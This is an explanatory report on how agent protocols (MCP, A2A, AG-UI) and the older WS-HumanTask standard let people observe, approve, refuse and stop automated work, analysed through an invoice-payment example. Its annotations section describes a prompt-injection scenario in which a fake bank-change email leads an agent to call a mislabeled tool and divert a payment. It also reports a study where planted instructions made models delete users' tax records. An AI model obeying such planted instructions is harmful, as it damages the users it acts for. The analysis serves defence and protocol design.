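# How agent protocols bring a person into the loop: MCP, A2A and AG-UI

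## What a person needs from a chain of AI agents, and how such a chain is built

An agent protocol is a shared message format that lets AI agents, the tools they call and the screens people look at work together, even when different companies built them. An AI agent here is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps toward a goal, such as comparing suppliers, filling in a form or making a payment. Without a common format, developers have to connect each pair of systems separately. Engineers in supply chain and financial services had to redo the same integration work for every new vendor, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

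Three protocols cover different links in a chain of agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another. The Agent-User Interaction Protocol (AG-UI) connects an agent to a user interface. Much of the traffic they carry concerns only machines, but some is for the human partner, the person on whose behalf the agents act: requests for confirmation, questions, states in which work waits for an answer, progress reports and stop messages.

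Suppose a person asks vendor A's assistant to get an invoice paid. The assistant delegates the job to vendor B's procurement agent, which calls vendor C's payment server. The person has a screen open only at vendor A. If the payment needs approval, the question has to travel back across two hops (a hop is a link between two systems), and the answer has to return the same way before any money moves. At each hop, a vendor's software may shorten the question, reword it or answer it without the person.

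### Observability, directability and common ground

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models could call tools, mostly in aviation, military command and robotics. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) named two traits that designers must build into automation from the start, observability and directability. Observability means users can see what the automated agents are doing and will do next, and directability means users can redirect the agents when they see a need to step in. They also argued many systems of people and machines perform adequately only because the people make up for equipment that communicates poorly.

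Two years later, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, placed directability within a broader account of how people coordinate. They argued that participants in any joint activity must agree to work together, be able to predict and direct one another, and maintain common ground. The agreement, which they call a Basic Compact, is often tacit and includes some commitment to align goals.

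Their list of challenges includes the idea of observability but not the word. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines observability as making the pertinent aspects of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, the task and the environment, observable to others. A friend does this when she texts that she is running late. Her text lets the person waiting in the restaurant make a sensible choice between ordering, moving the booking and going home.

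Klein and colleagues describe cockpit automation that compensates for ice on a wing without alerting the crew. The aircraft flies normally until the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, and the pilots then take over late and unprepared. Pilots also often could not tell what flight management systems were doing, why, or what they would do next. A procurement agent that reports only "in progress" and then "failed" would leave its user in much the same position.

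Johnson and colleagues treat predictability as a third requirement, separate from the other two. The older two are more convenient for judging a message format. An agent can send a message stating what it intends to do next, which makes the intention observable, but no message can make the agent's behavior reliable.

Klein and colleagues define directability as the capacity to deliberately assess and modify the actions of other parties as conditions and priorities change. A taxi passenger directs the driver by asking them to leave the motorway at the next exit. The request works if the driver hears it, accepts it and has not yet passed the exit. Refusing a proposed step, amending it, stopping work and redirecting it are separate acts, and a system may support one without the others. People can also direct an agent in advance through policies, which Klein and colleagues describe as explicit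 bounds on what an agent may do that people can change while the system runs. For example, a policy could limit the size of any payment.

It is harder to decide what should happen when the person doesn't answer. Johnson and colleagues discuss an earlier robot-control design by Fong, in which a navigating robot could ask its operator questions such as "Are these rocks?" or "Can I drive through?". If the operator did not answer in time, the robot decided for itself. That may be a reasonable rule for a slow vehicle on open ground, but for a payment it would make an unread notification count as consent. Any question put to a person therefore needs a rule for what happens if no answer comes.

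Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two parties share and know they share. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) studies how people build it up as they talk, a process called grounding. Speakers aim for a mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. The standard rises with the stakes and also depends on the kind of content. In recorded calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. Clark and Brennan say people also need to get bank accounts and dollar amounts word for word.

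In their account of conversation, an answer that fits the question is good evidence that the listener understood it. But "Approve" fits every approval request, including one the person has misread, so the click alone is weak evidence of understanding. A screen that makes the person check the payee and the amount comes closer to what callers do on the telephone.

The medium matters too. Clark and Brennan note that email reaches its reader late and out of sequence, so the reader has to imagine the context and remember what the message responds to. A person who receives an approval request an hour after giving the original instruction, in the middle of other work, has the same problem. The sender also cannot assume that anyone has noticed the request. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander still telephoned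 a staff officer, because he could not tell from the display whether the officer had seen the event.

More messages are not necessarily better, because every signal takes someone's time and attention. Klein and colleagues list controlling these demands as one of their ten challenges. They observe that alarms with fixed thresholds tend to go off too early or too late. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to aim for sufficient observability and directability rather than the maximum.

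These works are also a limited guide to agent protocols because they draw on studies of cockpits, field exercises, robots and recorded talk between people, and assume that the parties are engaged in the same activity. Klein and colleagues doubted that any automation of their day or the near future could enter fully into a Basic Compact. No such agreement exists between a person and the third company's payment server that processes their invoice. What the person can see or change depends on which messages reach the screen and how each vendor's software handles the reply.

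### Who talks to whom in each protocol

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the person uses, such as a chat program. It creates one client for each server it connects to, and each client exchanges messages only with its own server. The server offers tools, such as a database search or a payment function, along with data and prompt templates. The host enforces consent requirements and handles the person's decisions about authorization. A server cannot contact the person directly, so when it needs something from them, it returns a request for input to the client, and the host determines how to present it.

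MCP also keeps the full conversation history with the host and gives servers only the context they need. This protects the user's privacy but reduces the common ground between the user and the server. A server that drafts a question has no record of the discussion that led to the call, so either the host adds the missing context or the user has to remember it.

In A2A, a client agent delegates work to a remote agent. The remote agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The client reads the card and sends a message. Longer work becomes a task with its own identifier and a sequence of states. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the design assumes the remote agent is opaque, so the client gets no access to its tools, memory, model or plan. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes the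 same boundary as a contract for assigning work and following the result.

Opacity lets competing companies cooperate without exposing their internal systems. It also limits what a person can observe, because the client receives only what the remote agent reports about its work. Both ends of an A2A link are software, and the Agentic AI Foundation presents agents' ability to delegate tasks "without a human brokering the handoff" as an advantage. A person takes part only through the application behind the client agent.

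AG-UI connects an agent to the user's screen. In Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, a web or mobile front end sends the user's message to the agent as a web request. The agent streams events back over the open connection, such as pieces of text or notice that a tool call has begun, and the front end can display them as they arrive. The integration also includes approval requests that the user answers before a function runs. The related Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents, and its proposed format for asking the user questions closely follows MCP's.

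The invoice chain can use all three main protocols. AG-UI connects vendor A's screen to vendor A's assistant, A2A connects the assistant to vendor B's procurement agent, and MCP connects the procurement agent to vendor C's payment server. Jones and Blount sketch a similar arrangement, in which a restaurant manager's agent negotiates with supplier agents over A2A and reads its own inventory system through MCP.

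MCP makes the host responsible for consent, assuming that the host is the application in front of the user. In the invoice version of the chain, the host is vendor B's procurement agent, but the user is looking at vendor A's screen.

### Governance and use

Two of the three protocols, MCP and A2A, are now under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, donated MCP in 2025 to the newly formed Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and A2A's first stable specification, version 1.0, followed in March 2026.

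A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the foundation counted more than 250 member organizations, up from fewer than 40 at its launch in December 2025. Four days earlier, the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) had reported 247. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI all back the foundation, even though they compete to sell agents.

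The most recent usage figures for MCP date from 28 July 2026, when the project released its current specification. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build MCP clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, put the number above 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Automated build systems can download the same library many times, so neither figure shows how many users MCP has. Anthropic's other figures are closer to actual use. Its directory for Claude lists over 950 MCP servers, and it says millions of people use them every day.

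The evidence for A2A consists mainly of endorsements and named deployments. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 150 supporting organizations in April, and the Agentic AI Foundation repeated that round figure in August. The foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* project page lists 1,289 contributors and 262 contributing organizations. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside other companies' apps. WeChat is integrating with such assistants so that users can start messages and calls through them. These accounts come from the protocol's backers and do not include the number of tasks that pass between agents each day.

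AG-UI was not among the five projects that the Agentic AI Foundation described when A2A joined. Microsoft supports it in the .NET and Python versions of its Agent Framework, and the company CopilotKit provides ready-made interface components for it. Developers can therefore build on AG-UI with mainstream tools, though this support is not evidence of how many have done so.

### Questions to ask of a protocol

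The questions below restate observability, directability and common ground in terms of messages, because the three concepts are too general to compare with a specification line by line. The right-hand column describes what a protocol would have to carry for each answer to be yes, using the invoice as the example.

| Need | Question | What the messages would have to carry |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Can the person see who is asking? | The identity of the system that raised the question, intact after every hop |
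| Observability | Can the person see what will happen? | The proposed action and its details, such as payee and amount, before it runs |
| Observability | Can the person see what state the work is in? | A status that distinguishes active work from work that waits for an answer, has finished or has failed |
| Directability | Can the person refuse? | A "no" that the receiver can tell apart from silence or a closed window |
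| Directability | Can the person amend? | Corrected values that reach the system about to act |
| Directability | Can the person stop the work? | A stop request, and a report of whether the work did stop |
| Directability | Can the person redirect it? | A new instruction that attaches to work already under way |
| Common ground | Does the question arrive with enough context to be understood? | The reason for the question and the task it belongs to, in terms the person can check |

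Including a field in a message format doesn't guarantee that a person will see the information it is meant to carry. The specification may let the sender leave the field blank, and it may not require the receiving application to display the contents. If the field for the requesting system's name is optional, the person with the invoice won't see that name when vendor B leaves it out or vendor A's screen has no place for it.

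The directability questions also depend on when a message arrives and what effect it has. If a valid stop request reaches vendor C after the transfer has gone out, the invoice is still paid. So it matters what the receiver must do with a refusal or a correction, and how the person learns the outcome.

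## WS-HumanTask: how web-service standards handled human work

Makers of business software had to answer most of these questions in the 2000s, when they had to fit approvals by clerks and managers into processes that otherwise ran between programs. Since the late 1980s, banks, insurers and government agencies had used workflow software, which kept a list of pending work for each employee and followed up on items that nobody had dealt with. Companies then began building their systems from web services, programs that other programs call over a network by exchanging XML messages.

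The Business Process Execution Language (BPEL) let a company specify the order in which a process calls web services and what happens when a call fails. A mortgage process could call a credit-check service, but BPEL had no standard way to ask a loan officer to approve the result. The committee in charge of BPEL acknowledged in its FAQ that "BPEL was not designed for human workflow", as quoted by Cover Pages, an online archive on markup languages.

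Method and Style's *BPEL4People Revisited*, an undated critique from before any specification existed, describes how vendors usually worked around the gap. The process called a separate task management service, which put the task on an employee's worklist. The process then waited for that service to call back with the result. Each vendor had its own version, so a company could not count on one vendor's worklist to show another vendor's tasks.

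### From a white paper to a committee specification

IBM and SAP proposed a common approach in a 2005 white paper, according to SAP's *BPEL4People and WS-HumanTask in public review* (2009). In June 2007 they published two specifications with Active Endpoints, Adobe, BEA and Oracle, according to *Specifications* by OASIS, the industry consortium that maintains BPEL. BPEL4People extended BPEL with a "people activity", a step that a person carries out. WS-HumanTask defined the task itself: its states, the people involved and the messages that control it. Any application can use WS-HumanTask, with or without BPEL.

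The companies took both documents to OASIS in January 2008. Red Hat, Sun and Software AG had joined them by the time OASIS (2008) announced the new committee that February. The charter, reproduced in Microsoft's *OASIS Call for Participation in BPEL4People*, set a target of 18 months from the first meeting on 5 March 2008. The committee took 29 months, approving version 1.1 of both documents as Committee Specifications on 17 August 2010. Neither advanced to the next level, a full OASIS Standard.

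### What the process sends and what the person sees

The WS-HumanTask 1.1 specification (Clément, König and colleagues, 2010) treats a human task as a service that a person performs. It divides the work among three programs. The task parent is the application that needs the person, such as a mortgage process. The task processor creates the task and tracks its state. The task client shows employees their tasks and passes on their actions. The three programs can come from different vendors, and one client can show tasks from several processors in a single list.

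A task includes a name, a subject line of up to 254 characters and a longer description for the person to read, in as many languages as the designer supplies. The processor fills in details from the request, so a subject line can show the amount of an insurance claim and the customer's name. The definition can also list the possible outcomes, such as Approve and Reject, which a client might display as buttons. A "lean task", meant for simple requests, lists only the fields to fill in (text, numbers, dates, yes-or-no answers, choices from a list) and lets the software generate the form. The specification doesn't cover screen layout, so a conforming client can put the description where few approvers will read it.

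### The life of a task

Seven roles determine who can do what:

- The task initiator is the person who created the task.
- Potential owners are the people who may take it on.
- The actual owner is the one who has.
- Excluded owners may not take it on.
- Task stakeholders are responsible for overseeing the task and its outcome.
- Business administrators have the same powers as stakeholders, but over all tasks of that type.
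- Notification recipients are told about events and need not act.

A WS-HumanTask processor must ensure that every running task has at least one stakeholder and one business administrator, so someone is always responsible if the task gets stuck.

A new task starts in the *Created* state. The processor identifies the potential owners, often by querying a staff directory. If the query fails or finds nobody, the processor still has to create the task, which then waits until a business administrator nominates someone. A task can also wait in this state for a set activation time.

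A task with several potential owners becomes *Ready*, and any of them can claim it. Whoever claims it becomes the actual owner, and the task moves to *Reserved*. A task with a single potential owner goes directly to Reserved. When the owner starts work, the task moves to *In progress*. Someone can suspend a task in any of these three states, optionally for a fixed period, and a *Suspended* task returns to its earlier state when it resumes.

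A task can end in five ways. A task to review an expense claim ends as *Completed* even if the approver rejects the claim, because the approver did the work. *Failed* means that the owner could not do the work and returned a fault the designer had defined, such as a missing receipt. *Error* means an unrecoverable technical failure. *Exited* means that the parent withdrew the task, and *Obsolete* means that someone skipped it as unnecessary. A process can therefore distinguish a refusal from an approver's inability to decide, and both from a request that nobody has taken up, which stays *Ready*.

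The table lists the main operations and the roles to which a processor must offer them. Vendors may also open several of them to other roles.

| Operation | Roles that must have it | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Potential owners | Ready | Reserved |
| Start | Potential owners, actual owner | Ready, Reserved | In progress |
| Stop | Actual owner | In progress | Reserved |
| Release | Actual owner | Reserved, In progress | Ready |
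| Delegate | Actual owner, stakeholders, business administrators | Ready, Reserved, In progress | Reserved |
| Forward | Actual owner, stakeholders, business administrators | Ready, Reserved, In progress | Ready |
| Suspend | Stakeholders, business administrators | Ready, Reserved, In progress | Suspended |
| Skip | Task initiator, stakeholders, business administrators | Created, Ready, Reserved, In progress | Obsolete |
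| Complete | Actual owner | In progress | Completed |
| Fail | Actual owner | In progress | Failed |

In WS-HumanTask, a person can hand a task over by delegating or forwarding it. Delegating gives the task to one named person, who immediately becomes its actual owner. Forwarding offers it to one or more other people in place of the person who forwards it, and one of them still has to claim it. In both cases, the task keeps its comments, attachments and partial results.

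The processor must reject any operation that doesn't fit the current state, and the rejected attempt must leave the state unchanged. If two managers press "claim" a second apart, the first gets the task and the second gets an error.

The approver's reply can contain more than a yes or a no. If the designer has given the output message a field for the amount, an approver can return a lower figure than the one requested. The processor keeps a history of each task, recording the time of every event, the resulting state, and the owner before and after. Stakeholders, the actual owner and the task initiator must be able to read this history.

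### Approval by a second person

Companies often require two people to approve a transfer of money, a control that the charter calls the four-eyes principle or separation of duties. WS-HumanTask supports this control through excluded owners, whom the processor removes from the set of potential owners and who cannot claim or start the task.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla can all approve payments, and Ana has given the first approval. When her task finishes, the reply to the process can name her as its actual owner. The process puts her name into the request for the second approval, and the definition of that task excludes whoever the request names, so only Ben and Carla can claim it. If Ben were the only other approver, the task would be assigned to him automatically, in the Reserved state.

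The control depends on identifying each person correctly. Clément and colleagues leave the method of authentication to the implementer, so an employee with two accounts could pass as two people. The name field in the reply is also optional, and if the first processor leaves it out, the process needs another way to identify whom to exclude.

An excluded owner must not perform any operation on the task, whatever other roles she holds. This rightly prevents an employee from skipping the approval of her own expense claim. Read literally, the rule also prevents her from looking up the task's history, which she could otherwise do as its initiator. She has to find out what happened to her claim some other way, such as from the expense application or a separate notification.

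### Deadlines and escalation

A task can have two kinds of deadline, both measured from when the task is created. A start deadline requires the task to be In progress by a certain time, so claiming it is not enough. A completion deadline requires the task to have reached one of the five final states.

A missed deadline triggers escalations but does not itself change the task's state. Each escalation has an optional condition and exactly one action, which is either a notification or a reassignment. A reassignment replaces the potential owners and makes the task Ready again. A designer who wants both actions writes two escalations.

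Clément and colleagues give the example of an insurance claim that nobody has started to review within three days. If the claim is for less than 10,000, the potential owners get a reminder, and the regional manager is also notified if the priority is high. If it is for 10,000 or more, the task goes to a particular employee, Alan.

Under these rules, a request stays unanswered however many deadlines pass. This is safer than the rule in Fong's robot, which decided for itself when its operator did not reply in time. But designers can add completion conditions that let a task finish without an answer. In one of the specification's examples, a task can complete automatically once a set time has passed since work on it began. In another, a claim approval sent to several people at once can finish before any of them has started, provided the amount is below 1,000. Whether silence can count as consent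 therefore depends on the task's definition, which the approver may never see.

### Withdrawing a task and reporting back

A process may no longer need an answer if the customer cancels the order or another branch fails. Older workflow systems could remove the task from the worklist themselves because one program managed both the process and the tasks. Once the task processor became a separate service, the two programs needed a way to exchange updates.

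The parent and the processor set up a channel when the parent creates the task. The parent's request includes the address of a registration service. The processor registers there and gives an address for receiving control messages, and the parent replies with its own address. Each side can then notify the other of events that affect the task.

Normally, the processor returns the person's answer or the fault that the person reported. If someone skips the task, the processor instead sends the parent a *Skipped* message, and if the task ends abnormally, it sends *Fault*. No result follows in either case. The parent can send *Exit* to withdraw the task, and the processor must then stop work on it.

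No message confirms that a withdrawn task has ended, and under the specification the processor should not send a response after an exit. Cooperative cancellation in newer agent protocols works the opposite way, since the receiver must acknowledge a stop request but need not obey it. An approver may also finish while the exit message is in transit, so a parent must handle approvals that arrive after it has withdrawn the task.

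An exit also ends any subtasks, and suspending a task suspends its subtasks. But the specification is written for a single task processor that manages a task and all its subtasks. It doesn't describe a chain in which each company runs its own processor and passes part of the work to the next.

### An expense approval over two days

Priya files a €640 hotel bill on Monday morning. Such claims need approval from a team leader, and the team leaders are Priya, Omar and Lena. The task definition excludes the person who filed the claim. It also sets a start deadline of 24 hours. If no one has started the task by then, an escalation reassigns it to Ruth, the finance manager.

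| Time | Event | State |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The expense process creates the task, and Omar and Lena are its potential owners | Ready |
| Monday 16:00 | Omar sees the task on his list but does not claim it | Ready |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The deadline passes, and Ruth replaces Omar and Lena as potential owner | Ready |
| Tuesday 09:40 | Ruth claims the task | Reserved |
| Tuesday 09:45 | Ruth starts her review | In progress |
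| Tuesday 09:52 | Ruth completes the task with the outcome Reject | Completed |

The expense process receives a reply that the claim was rejected and, if the processor fills in the optional field, that Ruth made the decision. The task's history shows that nobody acted on it for the first 24 hours.

This design has a flaw, because it also escalates tasks that someone has claimed but not started. If Omar had claimed the task at 16:00 on Monday and left the review for the next day, the task would have been Reserved at the deadline, and the escalation would still have taken it from him. A designer who wants to escalate only unclaimed tasks has to add a condition that checks whether the task has an actual owner. Claimed tasks that nobody works on then need a completion deadline.

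Suppose Priya finds an error and withdraws the claim in the expense application at 09:48. The process sends an exit message, and the task becomes Exited while Ruth is still reading. When she presses Reject at 09:52, the processor blocks the operation because only a task in progress can be completed. The exit message goes to the processor, not to Ruth, so whether she learns of the withdrawal earlier depends on how often her task client checks for changes.

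### Implementation and uptake

To become an OASIS Standard, a specification needs three statements of use, in which organizations declare that they have used it. In June 2010, a message on the committee's OASIS mailing list mentioned one vendor with a commercial implementation of earlier drafts. The committee did not yet have three statements in August, but the minutes of that month's meeting, in the OASIS archive, record a unanimous decision to seek OASIS Standard status as soon as it did. A month later the committee's chair, Ings (2010) of IBM, told members that no more companies had come forward and that the group would probably become inactive.

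The committee met occasionally after that to correct errors. In August 2012, Ings (2012) submitted a draft that fixed about a dozen minor defects in WS-HumanTask and noted that the committee had no plans to take the work further. OASIS's *15-day Public Review for WS-HumanTask v1.1* (2012) invited comments on that draft until 26 September. OASIS's technical committee administrator closed the committee on 7 November 2016, according to its OASIS page.

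The documented obstacle to standard status was that too few companies were willing to declare that they used the specifications. The reason is not in these records, and the explanations that have been offered are closer to conjecture.

Method and Style predicted trouble based on the white paper alone. It argued that existing BPEL engines would not be able to run the new people activity, and that most vendors could already handle human tasks without it. The white paper described five ways to connect a process to a task, and Method and Style expected only well-funded companies such as IBM and SAP to implement all of them. It also said that the vendors who cared most about human tasks mostly disliked BPEL.

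These objections apply more strongly to BPEL4People than to WS-HumanTask. The critique recommended standardizing the task management service and its links to the process and the worklist. WS-HumanTask did much of that, and didn't require BPEL. It was still a lot of work to implement, since a conforming processor has to support 48 operations for participants, not counting administrative ones. That may also have put vendors off, though this is an inference from the number of operations.

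Microsoft's absence may also have mattered. BPEL was based on two earlier languages, one of them Microsoft's, but the committee's listed supporters included no one from the company. The developer who posted the call for participation on its site planned to watch "from the sidelines".

BPMN 2.0, the standard for process diagrams that the Object Management Group published in 2011, kept some of the vocabulary. Its "user task" also has potential owners and an actual owner. BPMN does not define operations such as claim, delegate and forward, so how they work depends on the product. To set a deadline, a designer attaches a timer to the task and draws what should happen when the timer runs out.

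The white paper also foresaw that human tasks might be automated. Method and Style reports that IBM wanted companies to be able to replace a human task with an automated business rule without changing the process that calls it. If the rule and the person send back the same kind of message, a reply of "approved" doesn't show which of them decided unless it also names the owner.

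## MCP tool annotations and the confirmation prompt

WS-HumanTask defined a request, states and a reply for approvals. MCP defines no equivalent for the confirmation prompt that a host shows before it lets a tool run, which is the question users see most often. The host's developer decides when to ask, what to show and how long an approval lasts. Server authors can influence those decisions by adding annotations, which are hints about what each tool does.

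### From the model's proposal to the tool call

Suppose an agent has access to a payment server, and its user wants an invoice paid. The call goes through six steps:

1. The MCP client asks the server for its tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs, plus any annotations.
2. The host gives this list to the language model.
3. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, such as the invoice number and the amount.
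4. The host checks the proposed call against its own rules. It may run the call, block it or ask the user.
5. If the call goes ahead, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and inputs.
6. The server carries out the call and returns a result, which the host passes to the model.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines the messages between client and server, but user confirmation happens inside the host. The `tools/call` request has no field for approval, so it looks the same whether the user clicked "Allow", an earlier setting allowed the call or the host never showed a prompt. If the user refuses, the client sends no request, and the server receives no sign that a call was considered. To get input from the user, the server has to send a separate request, which MCP calls elicitation.

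According to the official tools page of the Model Context Protocol, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop with the ability to deny" tool calls. In technical standards, MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a strong recommendation that developers may depart from if they have a good reason and have weighed the consequences. An application that runs every call without asking can therefore still conform to MCP.

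The page also recommends, but does not require, that applications show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one and ask the user to confirm operations. A later passage recommends confirmation only for "sensitive operations", which it does not define. It also recommends showing the user a tool's inputs before sending them to the server, so that the user can spot data going somewhere it shouldn't.

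### The four hints and their defaults

Annotations entered the specification in March 2025. Apart from a display title, there are four, each true or false. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Nuri, 2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, lists the same four.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a host might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change anything | False | Skip the prompt if true |
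| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite data, as opposed to only adding it | True | Warn the user if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same inputs has no further effect | False | Retry a failed call if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | True | Check the results for untrusted content if true |

The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that are not read-only. The defaults are cautious, so a host that follows them treats a tool with no annotations as one that might destroy data.

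The idempotent hint matters most when a reply gets lost. If the connection drops after a payment request, the client can't tell whether the money went out, and sending the request again could pay the supplier twice. The open-world hint has more to do with the content a tool returns, because a web page or email may contain planted instructions that the model then follows, an attack known as prompt injection.

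The right label for a payment is less clear. A payment adds a transaction and deletes nothing, so a server author could read "destructive" narrowly and set the hint to false. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts moving money as destructive because it is hard to undo. A host can rely on the hint to protect its user's money only if server authors also count payments as destructive.

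### Why the source of a hint matters

The server that provides a tool also writes its annotations. A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and use it to delete files, and an honest author can copy the wrong label from another tool. Hosts MUST therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, whereas the advice on confirmation prompts is not binding.

The protocol's contributors disagreed from the start about how useful such hints were. According to a blog post on annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. Model Context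 Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# programmers, is closer to Hosmer's position and advises clients never to base decisions about tool use on an untrusted server's annotations.

If a tool is falsely marked as read-only, a host that trusts the hint may run it without asking the user. Falsely marking a tool as destructive is less risky because it only leads to an unnecessary prompt. A cautious host could therefore accept hints that add a confirmation prompt and ignore hints that would remove one.

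The specification does not define what makes a server trusted. According to the maintainers' post, most clients trust any server the user has installed, whether it is a company's internal server or one from a stranger.

### A host that asks only about destructive calls

Suppose the payment server offers four tools, and the host trusts their annotations. The host uses the default value for any annotation the server leaves out and prompts the user only for destructive calls.

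| Tool | What it does | Annotations from the server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_invoice` | Reads an invoice | `readOnlyHint: true` | Runs without a prompt |
| `add_note` | Adds a comment to an invoice | `destructiveHint: false` | Runs without a prompt |
| `update_bank_details` | Overwrites a supplier's account number | `destructiveHint: false` (wrong) | Runs without a prompt |
| `send_payment` | Pays an invoice | None | Prompts the user |

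An attacker emails the user a fake notice that the supplier has changed banks. The agent reads the email and calls `update_bank_details`, which runs without a prompt because it is mislabeled. The agent then calls `send_payment`, and the user sees a prompt with the correct invoice, supplier and amount. The prompt doesn't show the account number, which isn't an input because the server looks it up itself. The user approves the payment, and the money goes to the attacker.

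The payment prompt worked as designed, but it came too late, after the agent had changed the bank details. A stricter policy that exempts only read-only tools would have triggered a prompt before that change, but also before every new comment. Neither policy would have helped if the server had marked `update_bank_details` as read-only.

### How hosts decide when to ask

Yao and colleagues traced what 41 open-source hosts do by default when a model proposes an ordinary MCP call. Microsoft's code editor VS Code prompts the user unless the tool is marked read-only or its server runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the server can reach. OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, skips the prompt if a tool is marked as not destructive and as either read-only or confined to a closed domain. Both would have prompted the user about `update_bank_details`, since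 its server declares only that the tool is not destructive.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has moved away from asking about each action. By default, it asked before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users could reduce the prompts with allow-rules, which approve certain commands in advance, or turn them off for a session. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

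Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Tools on a fixed list, such as those that read or search files, run immediately, and so does anything covered by a narrow allow-rule. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review them later. Everything else, including shell commands and calls to external tools, goes to a classifier, a model that judges whether the user authorized the action. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

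Of the 41 hosts that Yao and colleagues examined, 32 have no approval step by default. Seven, including VS Code, prompt for ordinary calls. Codex CLI uses annotations to decide whether to prompt, and Qwen Code uses a classifier. The 32 without an approval step are 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 development kits for building agents, though 12 of the kits let a programmer add one. A company might use such a kit to build a program like Vendor B's procurement agent in the invoice chain.

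Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) studied a much larger group of 1,723 GitHub applications in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*. They used a language model to classify the code and found that 37.2% had a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it, while 90.8% kept some log of MCP activity. A log lets someone reconstruct a mistaken payment afterwards, but it doesn't give the user a chance to refuse it. The 37.2% includes approval steps that users have to switch on, so it doesn't show how many people see a prompt.

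To test what harm the missing prompts could allow, Yao and colleagues asked agents built with four of the kits to delete one note from a list that also contained a planted instruction to delete the user's tax records. Four of the five low-cost models they tried deleted the tax records in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never attempted it. They also ran Codex CLI and another host, Crush, interactively on a simpler deletion task. Both showed a prompt before any call reached the server, and cancelling at the prompt prevented the deletion.

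### The Agent Client Protocol's permission request

MCP has no standard confirmation prompt because the same host talks to the model and shows the prompt to the user. The Agent Client Protocol splits these jobs between a coding agent, which talks to the model and proposes actions, and a code editor, which shows the prompt. Because the two programs may come from different companies, version 1 of the protocol standardizes the prompt.

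To request approval, an agent sends the editor a `session/request_permission` message with the proposed tool call and a list of possible answers. Each answer has a label, which the editor can put on a button, and a kind: allow once, allow always, reject once or reject always. The description of the tool call can include a title, a category such as "edit" or "delete", the affected files and the raw inputs. For an edit, the agent can also send the old and new text, so the editor can show the change before the user approves it.

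The editor replies with the user's choice. If the user cancels the agent's whole turn before answering, the editor must reply "cancelled" instead, so the agent can tell a refusal from an abandoned question. The reply has no field for a correction, so a user who would accept the command in a different folder has to reject it and explain the change in a new message.

The protocol allows agents to request permission before a tool call but doesn't require it. Editors may answer these requests automatically according to the user's settings, and the agent then receives the same response as if the user had clicked.

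### How many tools have annotations, and how accurate they are

Estimates of how many tools have annotations vary with the sample. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those in the official registry that run on the user's own machine and are distributed through npm, a JavaScript package registry. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. Developers seem to decide whether to annotate a server as a whole, since 72 servers had annotations on every tool, 122 had none, and no server had them on only some. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools.

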